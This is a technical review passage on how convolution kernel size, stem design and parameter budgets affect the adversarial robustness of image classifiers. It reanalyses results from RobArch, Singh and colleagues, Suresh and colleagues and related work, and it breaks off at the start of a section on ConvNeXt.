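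Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Bai and co-authors in which vision transformers were no more robust than convolutional networks once the models were similar in size, contrary to what many researchers had believed. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, scored 35.50%, and a ResNet-50 with 26 million weights and a smoother activation function scored 35.51%.

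### Larger kernels in ResNet-50

RobArch started from ResNet-50, which has a stem followed by four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block narrows its input with a 1×1 layer, applies a standard 3×3 convolution to the narrowed channels and widens the result with another 1×1 layer. Peng and colleagues changed the middle layer of every block to 5×5 or 7×7 and changed nothing else. They used fast adversarial training with a training budget of 5/255, which had given the best balance in a preliminary test, and measured accuracy under PGD-10 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

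| Kernel size | Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 2/255 | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.56M | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 5 | 45.68M | 56.73% | 44.55% | 32.77% | 14.62% |
| 7 | 75.86M | 59.70% | 47.28% | 34.67% | 14.99% |

Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 4.24 points while the number of weights tripled. This was larger than the gain in either CIFAR-10 experiment after adversarial training. At 8/255, going from 5×5 to 7×7 added only 0.37 points. Peng and colleagues concluded that larger kernels were a promising way to scale up a network, because the extra weights improved robustness.

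The growth in weights is easy to check. The 3×3 layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in the four stages, so together they hold

9 × (3·64² + 4·128² + 6·256² + 3·512²) ≈ 11.3 million weights.

Multiplying by 25/9 gives 31.4 million parameters at k = 5, and multiplying by 49/9 gives 61.6 million at k = 7. The increases of 20.1 and 50.3 million match the reported totals, which confirms that only the kernels changed.

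The last stage received 62.5% of the added weights because it holds 62.5% of the weights in the 3×3 layers. Extra capacity seems to help robustness least in that stage. When Peng and colleagues redistributed ResNet-50's blocks at a fixed parameter count, their best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages.

#### Paying for the kernels with width

Narrowing a 5×5 or 7×7 ResNet-50 to 25.56 million weights would mean multiplying all widths by about √(25.56/45.68) ≈ 0.75 at k = 5 and √(25.56/75.86) ≈ 0.58 at k = 7. The last stage's spatial layers would go from 512 channels to about 383 and 297, respectively.

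Peng and colleagues did not train these narrowed networks, and the comparison would have had its own confound. Their follow-up, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), defines a width-depth ratio as the number of channels in each stage's spatial layer divided by the stage's number of blocks, averaged over all stages except the last. Among networks of about 26 million weights, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50's ratio is 32. Narrowing it to offset the weights added by larger kernels would lower the ratio to 24 at k = 5 and about 19 at k = 7, closer to the favourable range, and any benefit from the new proportions would look like a benefit of the kernel. However, the networks in the favourable range used the saved weights for extra layers, so narrowing alone might not help.

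Several changes to ResNet-50 added few or no weights and did as well as larger kernels. The 5-8-13-1 arrangement reached 33.33% with 25.7 million weights, higher than the 5×5 network with 45.68 million. Moving a downsampling step from the stem to the first stage gave 33.08%. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, gave 34.07%, within 0.6 points of the 7×7 network, which has about three times as many weights.

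### Comparison with deeper and wider standard networks

Peng and colleagues also used the same fast recipe to train standard architectures, including Wide ResNet-50-2, which doubles the channels in the 3×3 layers, and deeper relatives of ResNet-50. The table compares them with the large-kernel versions of ResNet-50. The FLOPs and feature-map columns follow from the layer dimensions on 224×224 images. The feature-map column gives the number of values that the convolutional layers output for one image, most of which must stay in memory during training.

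| Network | Weights | FLOPs | Feature-map values | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, k = 3 | 25.6M | 4.1 billion | 11.1M | 30.43% |
| ResNet-50, k = 5 | 45.7M | 7.4 billion | 11.1M | 32.77% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.8 billion | 16.2M | 33.90% |
| ResNet-152 | 60M | 11.5 billion | 22.6M | 35.85% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69M | 11.4 billion | 14.4M | 34.10% |
| ResNet-50, k = 7 | 75.9M | 12.3 billion | 11.1M | 34.67% |

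Adding depth improved results more than enlarging the kernels did. ResNet-101 beat the 5×5 network by 1.1 points at the same parameter count, and ResNet-152 beat the 7×7 network by 1.2 points with 16 million fewer parameters.

The large gain from enlarging ResNet-50's kernels is about what adding a similar number of weights as extra channels would have given. The 7×7 ResNet-50 scored 0.57 points more than Wide ResNet-50-2 but had about 7 million more weights, and both gained about 0.084 points per million weights added to the ordinary ResNet-50. Wide ResNet-50-2 was slightly ahead on clean images (60.66% against 59.70%) and at 8/255, while the 7×7 network was slightly ahead at 2/255.

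### Fixed budgets of 46 and 104 million weights

Peng and colleagues ran stricter tests when they scaled up their own design. They had built RobArch-S, a 26-million-weight network, by adding one change at a time to ResNet-50 and keeping those that raised robust accuracy. The changes included the 5-8-13-1 arrangement, two-group convolutions, the relocated downsampling, SiLU and squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to its average value across the whole map. RobArch-S reached 39.88% robust accuracy at 4/255, 9.45 points above ResNet-50.

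They then raised the budget to about 46 million weights and trained three larger versions, one with 5×5 kernels, one with wider layers and one with more layers. The one with more layers did best and became RobArch-M. At about 104 million weights, they tried 7×7 kernels and wider layers on top of RobArch-M, along with two versions that were deeper but less wide.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 | Change from base |
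|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S (base) | 26.14M | 62.27% | 39.88% | |
| Kernel size 5 | 45.95M | 63.82% | 41.00% | +1.12 |
| More width | 46.16M | 63.52% | 41.43% | +1.55 |
| More depth (RobArch-M) | 45.90M | 64.40% | 42.06% | +2.18 |
| RobArch-M (base) | 45.90M | 64.40% | 42.06% | |
| Kernel size 7 | 103.89M | 64.08% | 40.70% | −1.36 |
| More width (RobArch-L) | 104.07M | 66.08% | 43.81% | +1.75 |
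| More width, 1.2 times the depth | 104.13M | 64.91% | 43.09% | +1.03 |
| More width, 1.4 times the depth | 104.14M | 65.28% | 42.85% | +0.79 |

The 7×7 result is the strongest evidence in the study. The 7×7 network had 58 million more weights than the 3×3 network it started from, but it was less accurate on clean images and at every attack budget. It also trailed RobArch-L by a large margin, 3.11 points. Yet in their summary guidelines, Peng and colleagues write that kernel size, depth and width "all contribute to the robustness" when scaling up, with depth the most effective. That describes the results at 46 million weights but not at 104 million. Elsewhere they acknowledge that larger kernels stopped being effective once the alternatives had the same parameter budget.

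#### What else changed with the kernels

The weight counts don't fully support the table's labels, which suggest that each network differs from its base in one respect. RobArch-S has 72, 144, 280 and 540 channels in its spatial layers, split into two groups. Enlarging the kernels in these layers from 3×3 to 5×5 adds about 12 million weights, for a total of 38 million. The network labelled "kernel size 5" has 45.95 million, so Peng and colleagues probably also widened it by about 10% to fill the budget. Part of its gain of 1.12 points may therefore come from width.

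The "more depth" network is also a mixture, because it adds width as well as depth. The layer widths in the follow-up by Peng and colleagues show that RobArch-M is about 17% wider than RobArch-S. The extra blocks alone would have brought RobArch-S to roughly 33 million weights, not 46 million. The win at 46 million is therefore for more depth and more width together, which makes the ranking of the three options less clear.

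At 104 million parameters, width confounds the kernel comparison much less. Changing RobArch-M's kernels from 3×3 to 7×7 alone gives about 101 million weights, so the network needed only slight widening to reach 103.89 million. The location of the added weights doesn't explain the failure either. RobArch-M's last stage has a single block and received only about 15% of the added kernel weights, compared with 62.5% in ResNet-50.

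A better explanation may be that RobArch-M's receptive field was already large enough. Its 37 blocks of 3×3 layers give a receptive field about 800 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide. The effective receptive field is smaller, so larger kernels could in principle still have helped. The comparison is also arguably unfair to 7×7 kernels, because Peng and colleagues chose the depth, width and other features of RobArch using 3×3 kernels. A network designed around 7×7 kernels might need fewer layers. Nobody appears to have searched for the best 7×7 network at this parameter count.

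#### Noise and single-step training

The RobArch paper reports one figure per network and mentions no repeated runs, so its random variation has to be estimated from other work. Peng and colleagues later trained five versions of ResNet-50 three times each with the same fast recipe, and evaluated each trained copy three times. The standard deviation at 4/255 ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 points. If RobArch's runs varied as much, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of up to about 0.4 points. The 0.43-point gap between extra width and 5×5 kernels at 46 million weights could then easily be chance. The 1.06-point gap between extra depth and 5×5 kernels probably isn't, and the 7×7 network's loss at 104 million weights almost certainly isn't.

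Catastrophic overfitting is an unlikely cause of the 7×7 RobArch-M's lower accuracy, although it did distort comparisons elsewhere in the same study. A ResNet-50 variant rearranged into 10, 16, 26 and 2 blocks reached 61.36% clean accuracy, about four points above its shallower neighbours, but only 27.23% at 4/255 and 5.67% at 8/255. Some of the networks with smaller kernels in the stem collapsed even more severely. In contrast, the 7×7 RobArch-M's clean accuracy fell slightly, and it lost between 1.0 and 1.4 points at each of the three attack budgets.

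It is less clear whether the ranking would hold under multi-step training. Peng and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, an intermediate design and RobArch-S, each with about 26 million weights, using multi-step attacks. The order stayed the same and the gaps were similar. The intermediate design led ResNet-50 by 6.18 points under fast training and 6.01 under multi-step training, and RobArch-S led the intermediate design by 3.27 and 2.52 points. All three networks have 3×3 kernels in the body. The paper reports no multi-step training or AutoAttack results for networks with larger kernels, so its conclusion about kernel size rests on one fast training recipe and one fairly weak attack.

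### Dilation and the "attack area"

Dilation spaces a kernel's weights apart, which widens its window without adding weights. With a dilation factor of 2, the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel cover a 5×5 window and are applied to every other cell. With a factor of 3, they cover a 7×7 window. Researchers can therefore compare window sizes at exactly equal weight counts and nearly equal FLOPs, which is hard to do otherwise.

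| Window | Dilated 3×3 kernel (25.56M weights) | Full kernel | Weights with full kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 30.43% | 30.43% | 25.56M |
| 5×5 | 28.38% | 32.77% | 45.68M |
| 7×7 | 27.97% | 34.67% | 75.86M |

Robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by 2.05 points with a dilation factor of 2 and by 2.46 points with a factor of 3. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a larger "attack area", meaning that a larger receptive field lets the attacker influence each unit through more pixels. They argue that full kernels still improve robustness because their extra capacity outweighs this harm, whereas dilation adds no capacity.

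The experiment supports the claim that a wider window alone does not help. It gives much less support to the claim that a wider window helps the attacker, because dilation also lowered clean accuracy, from 56.09% to 52.98% and 52.10%. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, the measure that Kurakin and colleagues used, was about 54% in all three networks. This ratio should have dropped if dilation had mainly made the networks more vulnerable to attack, so the dilated networks look like worse classifiers in general.

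Dilation has drawbacks that full kernels avoid. With a factor of 2, neighbouring output cells depend on separate sets of input cells, so the layer cannot compare adjacent values directly. In the last stage, where the map is 7×7, about half of the multiplications in a 3×3 kernel with factor 3 fall on padding, compared with 18% for an ordinary 3×3 kernel. Either effect could lower accuracy even without an attack. The results do show that a large kernel needs the weights inside its window, since a full 7×7 kernel scored 6.7 points higher than nine weights spread across the same window.

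### Moving weights between spatial and channel mixing

Larger kernels put a greater share of a network's weights in its spatial layers, which combine neighbouring positions. In ResNet-50 these layers hold 44% of all weights at k = 3, 69% at k = 5 and 81% at k = 7. Two other sweeps in RobArch moved weights between spatial and 1×1 layers while keeping the total number of weights and the kernel size fixed, so they indicate whether this shift is itself good or bad.

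The first sweep split the spatial convolutions into groups, from standard (one group) to depthwise, and spent the savings on extra channels.

| Groups | Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 25.56M | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 2 | 26.02M | 57.31% | 32.09% |
| 4 | 25.58M | 56.28% | 31.52% |
| 8 | 25.81M | 56.54% | 30.07% |
| 16 | 25.61M | 54.83% | 31.03% |
| One per channel (depthwise) | 25.52M | 55.17% | 30.45% |

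Two groups did best. Peng and colleagues describe a gradual decline beyond that, but 16 groups beat 8 by about a point, which suggests that these differences are partly noise. The depthwise network, with the most groups, was as robust as the standard one, at 30.45% against 30.43%.

This depthwise network would have been a good place to test large kernels. Its spatial layers hold only about 45,000 weights, and enlarging all their kernels to 7×7 would raise that to about 246,000, increasing the network's total parameter count by less than 1%. Peng and colleagues tested larger kernels only in networks with one or two groups, where larger kernels add close to the maximum number of parameters, so their negative result applies to standard and lightly grouped convolutions.

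The second sweep varied the width of each block's spatial layers relative to the layers around them. ResNet-50's spatial layers are a quarter as wide, an arrangement called a bottleneck. An inverted bottleneck, as in MobileNet V2, makes the spatial layers wider than the layers around them. With the total held near 26 million weights, robust accuracy was 30.11% at an eighth of the surrounding width, 30.43% at a quarter and 30.52% at a half. It then fell to 29.54% at equal width, 27.32% at twice the width and 25.30% at four times. Peng and colleagues concluded that inverted bottlenecks harm robustness, especially in the deeper stages.

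That conclusion may not transfer to modern large-kernel designs. The spatial layers in this sweep were standard convolutions, and at four times the surrounding width they held about 94% of the weights. To keep the parameter count equal, the channels between blocks had to shrink to 16, 32, 88 and 200, a tenth or less of ResNet-50's. The network may have failed because so little information could pass between blocks. ConvNeXt also has inverted bottlenecks, but it uses depthwise convolutions and places them in the narrow part of the block, so it does not need such narrow channels between blocks.

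The sweep suggests one reason why large standard kernels use weights poorly. Robust accuracy declined once the spatial layers held about 80% of the weights, which is their share in the 7×7 ResNet-50. This doesn't explain the result for RobArch-M, where 7×7 kernels were still harmful even though they brought the share to only about 65%.

### What to hold equal

RobArch held the number of weights equal, but a defender may care more about FLOPs, memory or training time. The standard networks trained alongside RobArch compare differently depending on the measure. ResNet-50 with 7×7 kernels does worse than ResNet-152 on weights and FLOPs. It does much better on feature-map values, because enlarging a kernel doesn't change the size of any feature map. It produces 11.1 million values per image, the same as the 3×3 version, while ResNet-152 produces 22.6 million.

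Feature maps take up most of the memory in training at ordinary batch sizes. For 64 images, the 7×7 network stores about 710 million feature-map values, more than nine times its number of weights. When GPU memory is nearly full, it is therefore easier to switch to larger kernels than to a deeper network, and doing so would add 4.24 points in ResNet-50.

The best place for large kernels can also depend on whether the budget is set in weights or FLOPs. Using 7×7 kernels only in the first stage of ResNet-50 adds 0.5 million weights and 1.5 billion FLOPs. Using them only in the last stage adds the same number of FLOPs but 31.5 million weights. The last stage has eight times as many channels, which multiplies the added weights by 64, but its feature map has a sixty-fourth of the positions, which keeps the added FLOPs the same. Large kernels in the first stage therefore use little of a parameter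 budget, but as much of a FLOPs budget as they would in the last stage. RobArch changed all four stages together, so its results don't show whether large kernels in the early stages alone would be worthwhile.

The same problem arises outside the robustness literature. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared three transformer designs by number of weights, FLOPs and speed, found that the ranking could reverse between measures, and recommends against relying on any single one. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) plotted the running time of ResNet-50 on a 64-core processor, and of ConvNeXt on a graphics processor, against FLOPs, weights and the size of the arrays each layer reads and writes. It warns that different measures can lead to opposite conclusions, and it also criticizes running time as a measure because it depends on the hardware. A 7×7 network might take longer to train than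 expected from its FLOPs on a machine tuned for 3×3 kernels, and adversarial training multiplies any such difference by the number of attack steps.

The choice of measure hardly matters for the 104-million-parameter comparison. The 7×7 version of RobArch-M needs about 27 billion FLOPs and the wider RobArch-L about 25 billion, so the 7×7 version also did worse at nearly equal FLOPs. It did worse than the original RobArch-M too, which has fewer weights, needs about 11 billion FLOPs and produces feature maps of practically the same size.

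### Matched budgets in other work

Papers were already matching budgets before 2023. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) describes an automatic search for robust networks at set FLOPs targets. At 1.56 billion FLOPs, its network scored 56.4% under a seven-step PGD attack, compared with 55.1% for RobNet-free, an earlier network also found by automatic search. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) presents a network with about as many weights as its competitors on CIFAR-10 but far more FLOPs, at 1.27 billion. It was the most robust under PGD-20, PGD-100 and AutoAttack. The paper concludes that both the number of weights and FLOPs affect robustness. That is plausible, but the search also changed the network's structure, so FLOPs may not explain all of its advantage.

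In their follow-up, Peng and colleagues verified their three principles, which concern depth and width, the stem, and the block's activation function and squeeze-and-excitation module. They used up to five training recipes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in networks with 26 to 267 million weights. All their blocks use 3×3 convolutions, so they did not test kernel size. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of kernel size with depth and width at a fixed parameter count.

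*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (June 2026) fits AutoAttack accuracy as a straight line in the logarithm of total training FLOPs. If that relation holds, tripling the compute adds about the same number of percentage points at any scale. A network with larger standard kernels should then gain some accuracy from its additional FLOPs alone, so comparisons of kernel size should control for compute as well as parameter count. The paper also uses 5×5 and 3×3 bilateral filters, which smooth an image while preserving its edges, but these are part of preprocessing and don't test the classifier's kernel size.

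*GRAPE* (2026) describes a method that adds parameters to a network during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the grown network reached 56.94% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with about 51.7% for a ResNet-18 trained at full size from the start. It had 21.4% fewer weights than the ResNet-18, and its FLOPs were within 1%. A variant that grew into exactly the ordinary ResNet-18 still reached 56.52%. This gain of nearly five points, with the same kernel sizes, weight count and FLOPs, is larger than the 4.24 points that 7×7 kernels added to ResNet-50.

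## Kernel size in the first layer

RobArch's 5×5 and 7×7 body kernels added tens of millions of weights, which made it hard to separate the effect of kernel size from that of network size. Changing the kernel size in the stem mostly avoids this problem. ResNet-50's stem is a 7×7 convolution that turns three colour channels into 64, so it has 49·3·64 = 9,408 of the network's 25.56 million weights. A 9×9 kernel would add 6,144 weights and increase the network's FLOPs by about 2%. The stem is also the only layer applied directly to the perturbed pixels, so the perturbation passes through it before reaching any later layer.

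### Stem kernels from 3×3 to 9×9

In RobArch, Peng and colleagues varied only the stem and left the 3×3 kernels in the body unchanged. They used the same fast adversarial training as in their other single-component tests.

| Stem | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 38.93% | 0.55% | 0.30% |
| 5×5 | 59.59% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 7×7 (ResNet-50) | 56.09% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
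| 9×9 | 55.75% | 31.19% | 13.63% |
| 7×7 with 96 channels | 57.29% | 32.06% | 13.74% |

The 3×3 and 5×5 networks suffered catastrophic overfitting. The 5×5 network had better clean accuracy than ResNet-50 but almost no robustness, which is typical of this failure. These two results therefore show that the single-step recipe broke down, not how robust a network with a small stem kernel can be. Peng and colleagues prefer 7×7 because a smaller first kernel gives a smaller receptive field. That can't fully explain the collapse, because networks with 2×2 and 4×4 stems trained normally under the same recipe. Their multi-step retraining covered only networks with 7×7 stems, so it doesn't show how robust networks with smaller stem kernels can be.

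The 9×9 stem gained 0.76 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and lost 0.34 points of clean accuracy. The 0.76-point gain comes from comparing two single runs, and given the variation between runs that Peng and colleagues measured later, it could be a small real gain or chance. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels gained about twice as much robust accuracy, improved clean accuracy, and also added a negligible number of weights. Peng and colleagues recommended more channels and kept the kernel at 7×7.

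### Stride, overlap and kernel size

A patch stem cuts the image into squares that don't overlap and applies the same filters to each, so its stride equals its kernel size. The design comes from vision transformers, and ConvNeXt uses a 4×4 version. A convolutional stem has a stride smaller than its kernel size, so neighbouring windows share pixels.

ResNet-50's stem shrinks the image fourfold in each direction, first with a stride-2 convolution and then with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. RobArch drops the pooling and halves the resolution inside the first stage instead, which Peng and colleagues call postponed downsampling in their follow-up study. *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, the supplement to that study, gives results for this stem and several patch-like ones. The ResNet-50 baseline scores slightly differently in the supplement than in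 RobArch (30.59% against 30.43% at 4/255). The other rows that appear in both papers have identical scores, so they almost certainly come from the same runs rather than a replication.

In the table, the number of reads per pixel is the average number of windows that contain a given pixel. It equals (k/s)², where s is the stride.

| Stem | Stride | Reads per pixel | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
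|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 with max-pooling (ResNet-50) | 2 | 12.3 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| 4×4 | 4 | 1 | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 2×2 | 2 | 1 | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| 4×4 | 3 | 1.8 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4×4 | 2 | 4 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4×4 | 1 | 16 | 56.72% | 33.20% |
| 7×7, postponed downsampling | 2 | 12.3 | 57.08% | 33.08% |

Overlap is the kernel size minus the stride, so no experiment can change one of the three and hold the other two fixed. The best available evidence comes from comparing pairs of rows:

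- **Same stride, larger kernel.** Going from 2×2 to 4×4 at a stride of 2 adds two pixels of overlap. Robust accuracy rose by 0.92 points and clean accuracy by 0.20.
- **Same kernel, smaller stride.** Reducing the stride of the 4×4 kernel from 4 to 2 also adds two pixels of overlap. Robust accuracy rose by 1.15 points and clean accuracy by 1.18.
- **No overlap in either stem.** Going from 4×4 patches to 2×2 patches makes the sampling finer. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.23 points, which is within the noise, and clean accuracy by 0.98.

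Finer sampling without overlap seems to help mainly on clean images, while overlapping windows improve accuracy under attack. Among the stems without max-pooling, robust accuracy rises with the number of windows that cover each pixel, apart from a near tie between the last two rows. This suggests that a larger stem kernel helps because its windows overlap more, although differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the stems exactly.

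The networks' later layers may run at different resolutions, which complicates the comparison. For the 2×2 stem, Peng and colleagues added a stride-2 step in the first stage to keep the total downsampling constant. They don't explain how they handled downsampling at strides of 3, 2 and 1. A stride of 3 can't produce ResNet-50's total downsampling factor of 32 if every later reduction is a halving. If the stride-1 stem passed larger feature maps to the body, its network also had more FLOPs, which could explain part of its lead.

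One result in RobArch suggests that resolution matters less than this worry implies. Peng and colleagues removed the max-pooling without adding a later reduction, so the whole body ran on maps with twice the width and height, which takes about four times the FLOPs. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 32.86%, slightly below the 33.08% of the network with postponed downsampling, which needs fewer FLOPs.

In the table, replacing the pooling helped more than any change in the stem's kernel size that trained successfully. The first and last rows have the same 7×7 kernel, stride and overlap in the convolution, but differ by 2.49 points. The 4×4 patch stem also beat ResNet-50's stem, though by less.

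Stem changes also help less when a network already has other improvements. In RobArch, using 96 stem channels in ResNet-50 added 1.63 points on its own, and postponing downsampling added 2.65. Together they added only 0.92 points to a version that already had a better arrangement of blocks and two-group convolutions.

### Convolutional stems under stronger training

All the stem results above come from fast training and a ten-step attack. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested stems with a stronger procedure. They trained on two-step attacks at 4/255 and evaluated with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. They also measured accuracy under two kinds of attack that they had not used in training. An ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation (here to 2), and an ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes (here to 75),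 which lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels.

For ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt, they replaced the 4×4 patch stem with two 3×3 layers of stride 2, each followed by normalisation and a smooth activation function. They made a similar change, with four layers, in ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and in an isotropic ConvNeXt, both of which start from 16×16 patches. The isotropic ConvNeXt keeps the same resolution throughout, as a transformer does, but uses depthwise convolutions instead of attention. The table shows the results after 50 epochs of training from random initial weights.

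| Network | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 60.5% | 31.7% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 62.1% | 33.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 61.5% | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 62.8% | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% |

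Under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by only 0.5 points, or 25 of the 5,000 images. The gain was 1.8 points in the isotropic network and 2.6 in ViT-S, both of which start from much larger patches. The ConvNeXt-T gain stayed between 0.5 and 1.0 points under three more elaborate training schemes, so it is probably real but small.

The gains against unseen attacks were much larger but less consistent. In ConvNeXt-T, the convolutional stem was 11.3 points better under ℓ2 in the basic setting. When Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from a network already trained on clean images, the two stems tied at 42.4%. Adding heavy data augmentation, such as blending pairs of images, reopened a gap of 9.7 points. The basic setting is the fairer test of the stem because the pretrained comparisons are slightly uneven. Ready-made weights existed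 only for the patch versions, so Singh and colleagues gave the networks with new stems another 100 epochs of clean training first.

These results qualify RobArch's case against small stem kernels, since 3×3 stems trained without trouble on two-step attacks. A stem's window can be larger than the kernels of its layers. The two 3×3 layers together cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels in each direction and move 4 pixels at a time. Replacing the 4×4 patch with them therefore reduced the kernel size, widened the window from 4 pixels to 7 and created an overlap of 3 pixels. It also added a layer and an activation function, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

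### First-layer filters up to 15×15

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) used the largest first-layer kernels, in *First line of defense*. They replaced the first layer of several standard networks with 256 filters of size 15×15, followed by 5×5 max-pooling, and argued that this layer filters out adversarial noise. They trained the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet networks without adversarial training and used it only on ImageNet, where they report that the new layer alone could not provide robustness.

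At this size, the new stem has 172,800 weights, almost two thirds as many as all of ResNet-20, the small CIFAR-10 network used to test each component separately. The attack was 40-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

| 15×15 kernel | 256 filters | 5×5 max-pooling | Clean accuracy | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 91.26% | 27.22% |
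| Yes | No | No | 85.68% | 45.54% |
| No | Yes | No | 91.16% | 29.91% |
| No | No | Yes | 88.35% | 45.37% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 86.64% | 40.12% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 80.99% | 51.71% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 89.72% | 49.92% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 83.09% | 59.93% |

The larger kernel alone raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6. Pooling alone gave the same robustness but lowered clean accuracy by only 2.9 points. When the other two changes were already in place, the larger kernel added 10 points.

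The advantage disappears as the budget grows. With 256 filters and pooling held fixed, Suresh and colleagues compared three kernel sizes under AutoAttack.

| Kernel size | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.63% | 45.89% | 10.49% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 87.39% | 53.70% | 19.66% | 0.95% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 83.34% | 55.23% | 27.12% | 2.97% | 0.00% |

A large first filter cannot block a strong attack by averaging alone. If a filter has weights w, a perturbation δ changes its output by Σwᵢδᵢ, which can reach ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where ε is the maximum change per pixel. A filter that averages n values has weights of 1/n and shrinks random noise by a factor of √n, or 15 for a 15×15 window on one channel. But an attacker who shifts every pixel in the window by ε in the same direction still changes the output by the full ε. Averaging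 removes fine-grained perturbations but leaves coarse ones, so the attacker can switch to a coarser pattern.

Suresh and colleagues support the filtering explanation with a modified signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the peak value of the input image by the average change the attack causes in the network's features. The ratio rose from 22.66 to 59.08 when only the kernel was enlarged. However, a layer that only scaled down all its outputs would also raise this ratio, because the peak comes from the image, not the features.

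They also claim to outperform adversarial training without its drawbacks, citing 36.47% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-20 against 55.14% for their own. The two figures probably come from different perturbation budgets. The adversarially trained network was trained at 8/255 and had 70.31% clean accuracy, so a drop to 36.47% at 1/255 would be surprisingly steep. Gavrikov and Keuper's similar ResNet-20 scored 36.88% at 8/255, a budget at which the network with the 15×15 filters scored zero.

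Max-pooling in the first layer helped these normally trained networks, slightly more with a stride of 2 than with a stride of 1. But in RobArch's adversarially trained networks, removing the stem's pooling was one of the best changes. Results on first-layer filters from normal training are therefore a poor guide to what will help under adversarial training.

#### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't lead to adversarial examples that exist. PGD then fails and the network looks robust, although an attack that gets around the bad gradients would succeed. Max-pooling could plausibly contribute, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. A common warning sign is higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, since a 40-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one.

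Five of the seven networks with the new first layer were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM at their main test budget, by at most 1.3 points. The ResNet-20, for example, had 59.98% accuracy under PGD and 59.56% under FGSM. Gradient masking could cause this, but so could a PGD step size that was too small. Other evidence points away from severe masking. At 8/255, the ResNet-20's accuracy was 0.85% under PGD and 12.35% under FGSM, which is the normal order. The gain at 1/255 also survived AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, an attack that doesn't use gradients. However, Square Attack is usually weaker than an effective gradient attack, and Suresh and colleagues report no attack designed around their new layer. The gain at 1/255 is probably mostly real, but its size is uncertain.

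In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested their own preprocessing in this way. The preprocessing adds random noise to the image and then smooths it, and their attack works on images that have been smoothed but have no added noise. Under this attack, the preprocessing still improved the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, but an especially large gain at perturbation budgets above 8/255 disappeared. They think gradient masking by the filter may have produced that extra gain.

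#### The adversarially trained version

On ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues put the 15×15 layer into a ResNet-50 and trained it on one-step attacks at 4/255. Its accuracy was 61.67% on clean images and 52.95% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.09% and 24.32% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work.

The paper doesn't restate the attack budget for this test, and its default is 1/255. A score of 52.95% at 4/255 would put this ResNet-50 four points above RobArch-L, which has four times as many weights as a standard ResNet-50 and was trained on multi-step attacks. The test budget was therefore probably 1/255. The 24.32% looks more like a result at a larger budget. The only other ImageNet baseline was a normally trained ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new first layer from that of adversarial training. A ResNet-50 with its original 7×7 stem, trained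 and attacked in the same way, would isolate the effect of the new layer as a whole. Another with 7×7 kernels but the new layer's 256 filters and 5×5 pooling would isolate the effect of kernel size.

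## Adversarially trained ConvNeXt and other large-kernel networks

Most of the evidence on large kernels in highly robust ImageNet networks concerns ConvNeXt, whose blocks have 7×7 depthwise kernels. Several groups trained it adversarially in 2022 and 2023, and each found it more robust than ResNets of similar size. But these comparisons are between whole networks, and the kernel is only one of about ten differences between a ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50. When Croce and Hein made the changes step by step, most of ConvNeXt's advantage appeared before they enlarged the kernels.

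### The ConvNeXt block and the cost of its kernel

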